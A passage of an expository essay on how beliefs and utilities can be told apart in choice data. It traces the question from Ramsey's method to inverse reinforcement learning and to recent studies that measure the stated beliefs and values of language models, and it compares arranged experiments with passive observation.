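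Smolin and Wilder note that differences in betting could come from risk aversion, so a model may refuse a bet without doubting the event. Their method does not measure how much a model values points, and it sets the scale of belief using the probabilities the model states rather than a test for an even chance. The results for GPT-5.6 Terra give this scale some support, because the model mostly acted at close to the instructed probabilities under all three instructions. If the scale were wrong, that would happen only if errors in the stated probabilities and in the assumed value of points cancelled out.

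It is also unclear which belief such a method measures when a model's reasoning varies. When two of the models reasoned about the same case several times, about half the variation in their stated probabilities depended on which line of reasoning they had followed. An investigator who measures utilities in one conversation and beliefs in another may therefore be combining answers that rest on different beliefs.

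Helzner's *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) comes closer to Ramsey's problem by treating both beliefs and utilities as unknown. In tests on simulated choices, a statistical model could estimate how closely an agent's choices followed expected utility. It could hardly separate beliefs from utilities, though, because a change in one can offset a change in the other, as in the rain example.

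Helzner then added choices between lotteries with stated probabilities. These choices depend on the agent's utilities but not on its beliefs about the world, so in principle the utilities can be recovered. But with the total number of choices held constant, the range of uncertainty about the utilities shrank by less than 1%. Helzner did not design the lotteries to be as informative as possible and left that for later work. The Stanford experimenters, by contrast, adjusted each offer based on earlier answers.

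He also applied the method to two 2024 models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using insurance claims and bets on urns of unknown composition. He tested whether making a model's answers more random changed how closely its choices followed expected utility, and found a clear effect in two of the four combinations of model and task. The models' beliefs and utilities remained uncertain.

Other researchers look for consistency without trying to separate probability from utility. *Utility Engineering* (2025) reports that language models have coherent systems of values. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes tests for models based on representation theorems, including a test of beliefs and preferences together. A model passes that test if some set of probabilities and some risk-averse utility scale would explain how it divides investments. As with Ramsey's axioms, passing does not show that the model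 used such probabilities and utilities to choose.

### Arranging choices or watching them

These methods differ mainly in what the investigator must know or assume at the start:

| Method | Takes as given | Infers |
|---|---|---|
| Ramsey | People maximize expected utility, and care nothing about a certain event | Utilities, then beliefs |
| Basic inverse reinforcement learning | Beliefs are correct | Rewards |
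| Evans and colleagues | Prior probabilities and a list of possible biases | Rewards, beliefs and biases together |
| Reddy and colleagues | Rewards in the first set of tasks | Beliefs, then goals in other tasks |
| Lang and Forré | What evaluators believe about each thing they see | What evaluators value |
| Smolin and Wilder | The value of the points in a bet | Beliefs |

An investigator who can arrange choices can learn more from each one. In the café example, the investigator could offer the walker lunch at either café with a guarantee that it will be open, so that the choice doesn't depend on the walker's belief. Suppose a walker who finds the near café shut has no time to go elsewhere, and the investigator uses coin tosses to measure utilities of 10 for lunch at the near café, 7 for lunch at the far one after the longer walk, and 0 for no lunch. If the walker is indifferent between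 the cafés without the guarantee, they believe to degree 0.7 that the near one is open. An observer who sees them walk to the far café can learn only that their degree of belief is probably below 0.7, and only if the observer knows the utilities.

Closely balanced choices are more informative for passive observers too. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) found that when people have to trade one type of mistake against another, their preferences are easier to identify if the decisions are more uncertain, because in a clear case almost everyone decides the same way whatever they care about.

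Passive observation has its own advantages. No experimenter could offer lotteries to the travellers behind 110 million trips. Those travellers also had real reasons to choose carefully and received no strange offers that might have changed their beliefs. But the observer has to wait for a useful variation to occur, such as the sign outside the café, and assume that it changed only beliefs or only rewards. Passive methods are therefore better suited to predicting behaviour in familiar conditions than to finding out what one person believes.

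### Influence and resemblance

Ramsey anticipated the problem that these programs face, but there is little evidence that his method influenced them. Neither Evans and colleagues nor Reddy and colleagues cite Ramsey or Davidson. They build on work by Ng and Russell and by Baker. Rawat and Rust trace the economic side to Daniel McFadden's models of choice in the 1970s and Rust's own work in the 1980s. Helzner cites Ramsey's 1926 essay, but for the argument that a person with inconsistent degrees of belief can be led into a certain loss. He cites Savage, von Neumann and Morgenstern, and others for the expected-utility standard.

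Ramsey's method still closely resembles Reddy and colleagues' method. Both measure one unknown in a situation where the other cannot distort the result, then use that measurement to find the other. Both also require the answer to hold when the prizes or goals change. Evans and colleagues' method has much less in common with Ramsey's, because it uses prior probabilities where he used a specially chosen event.

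Unlike Ramsey's method, the newer programs can also use long sequences of actions, allow for mistakes, and follow a person's beliefs as they change. Models like Baker's partly answer Suppes's complaint that decision theory was static, because they describe how people revise their beliefs when they see something new. But they usually treat what the person wants as fixed, so they would have trouble with the Stanford music students, who changed their minds about the records.
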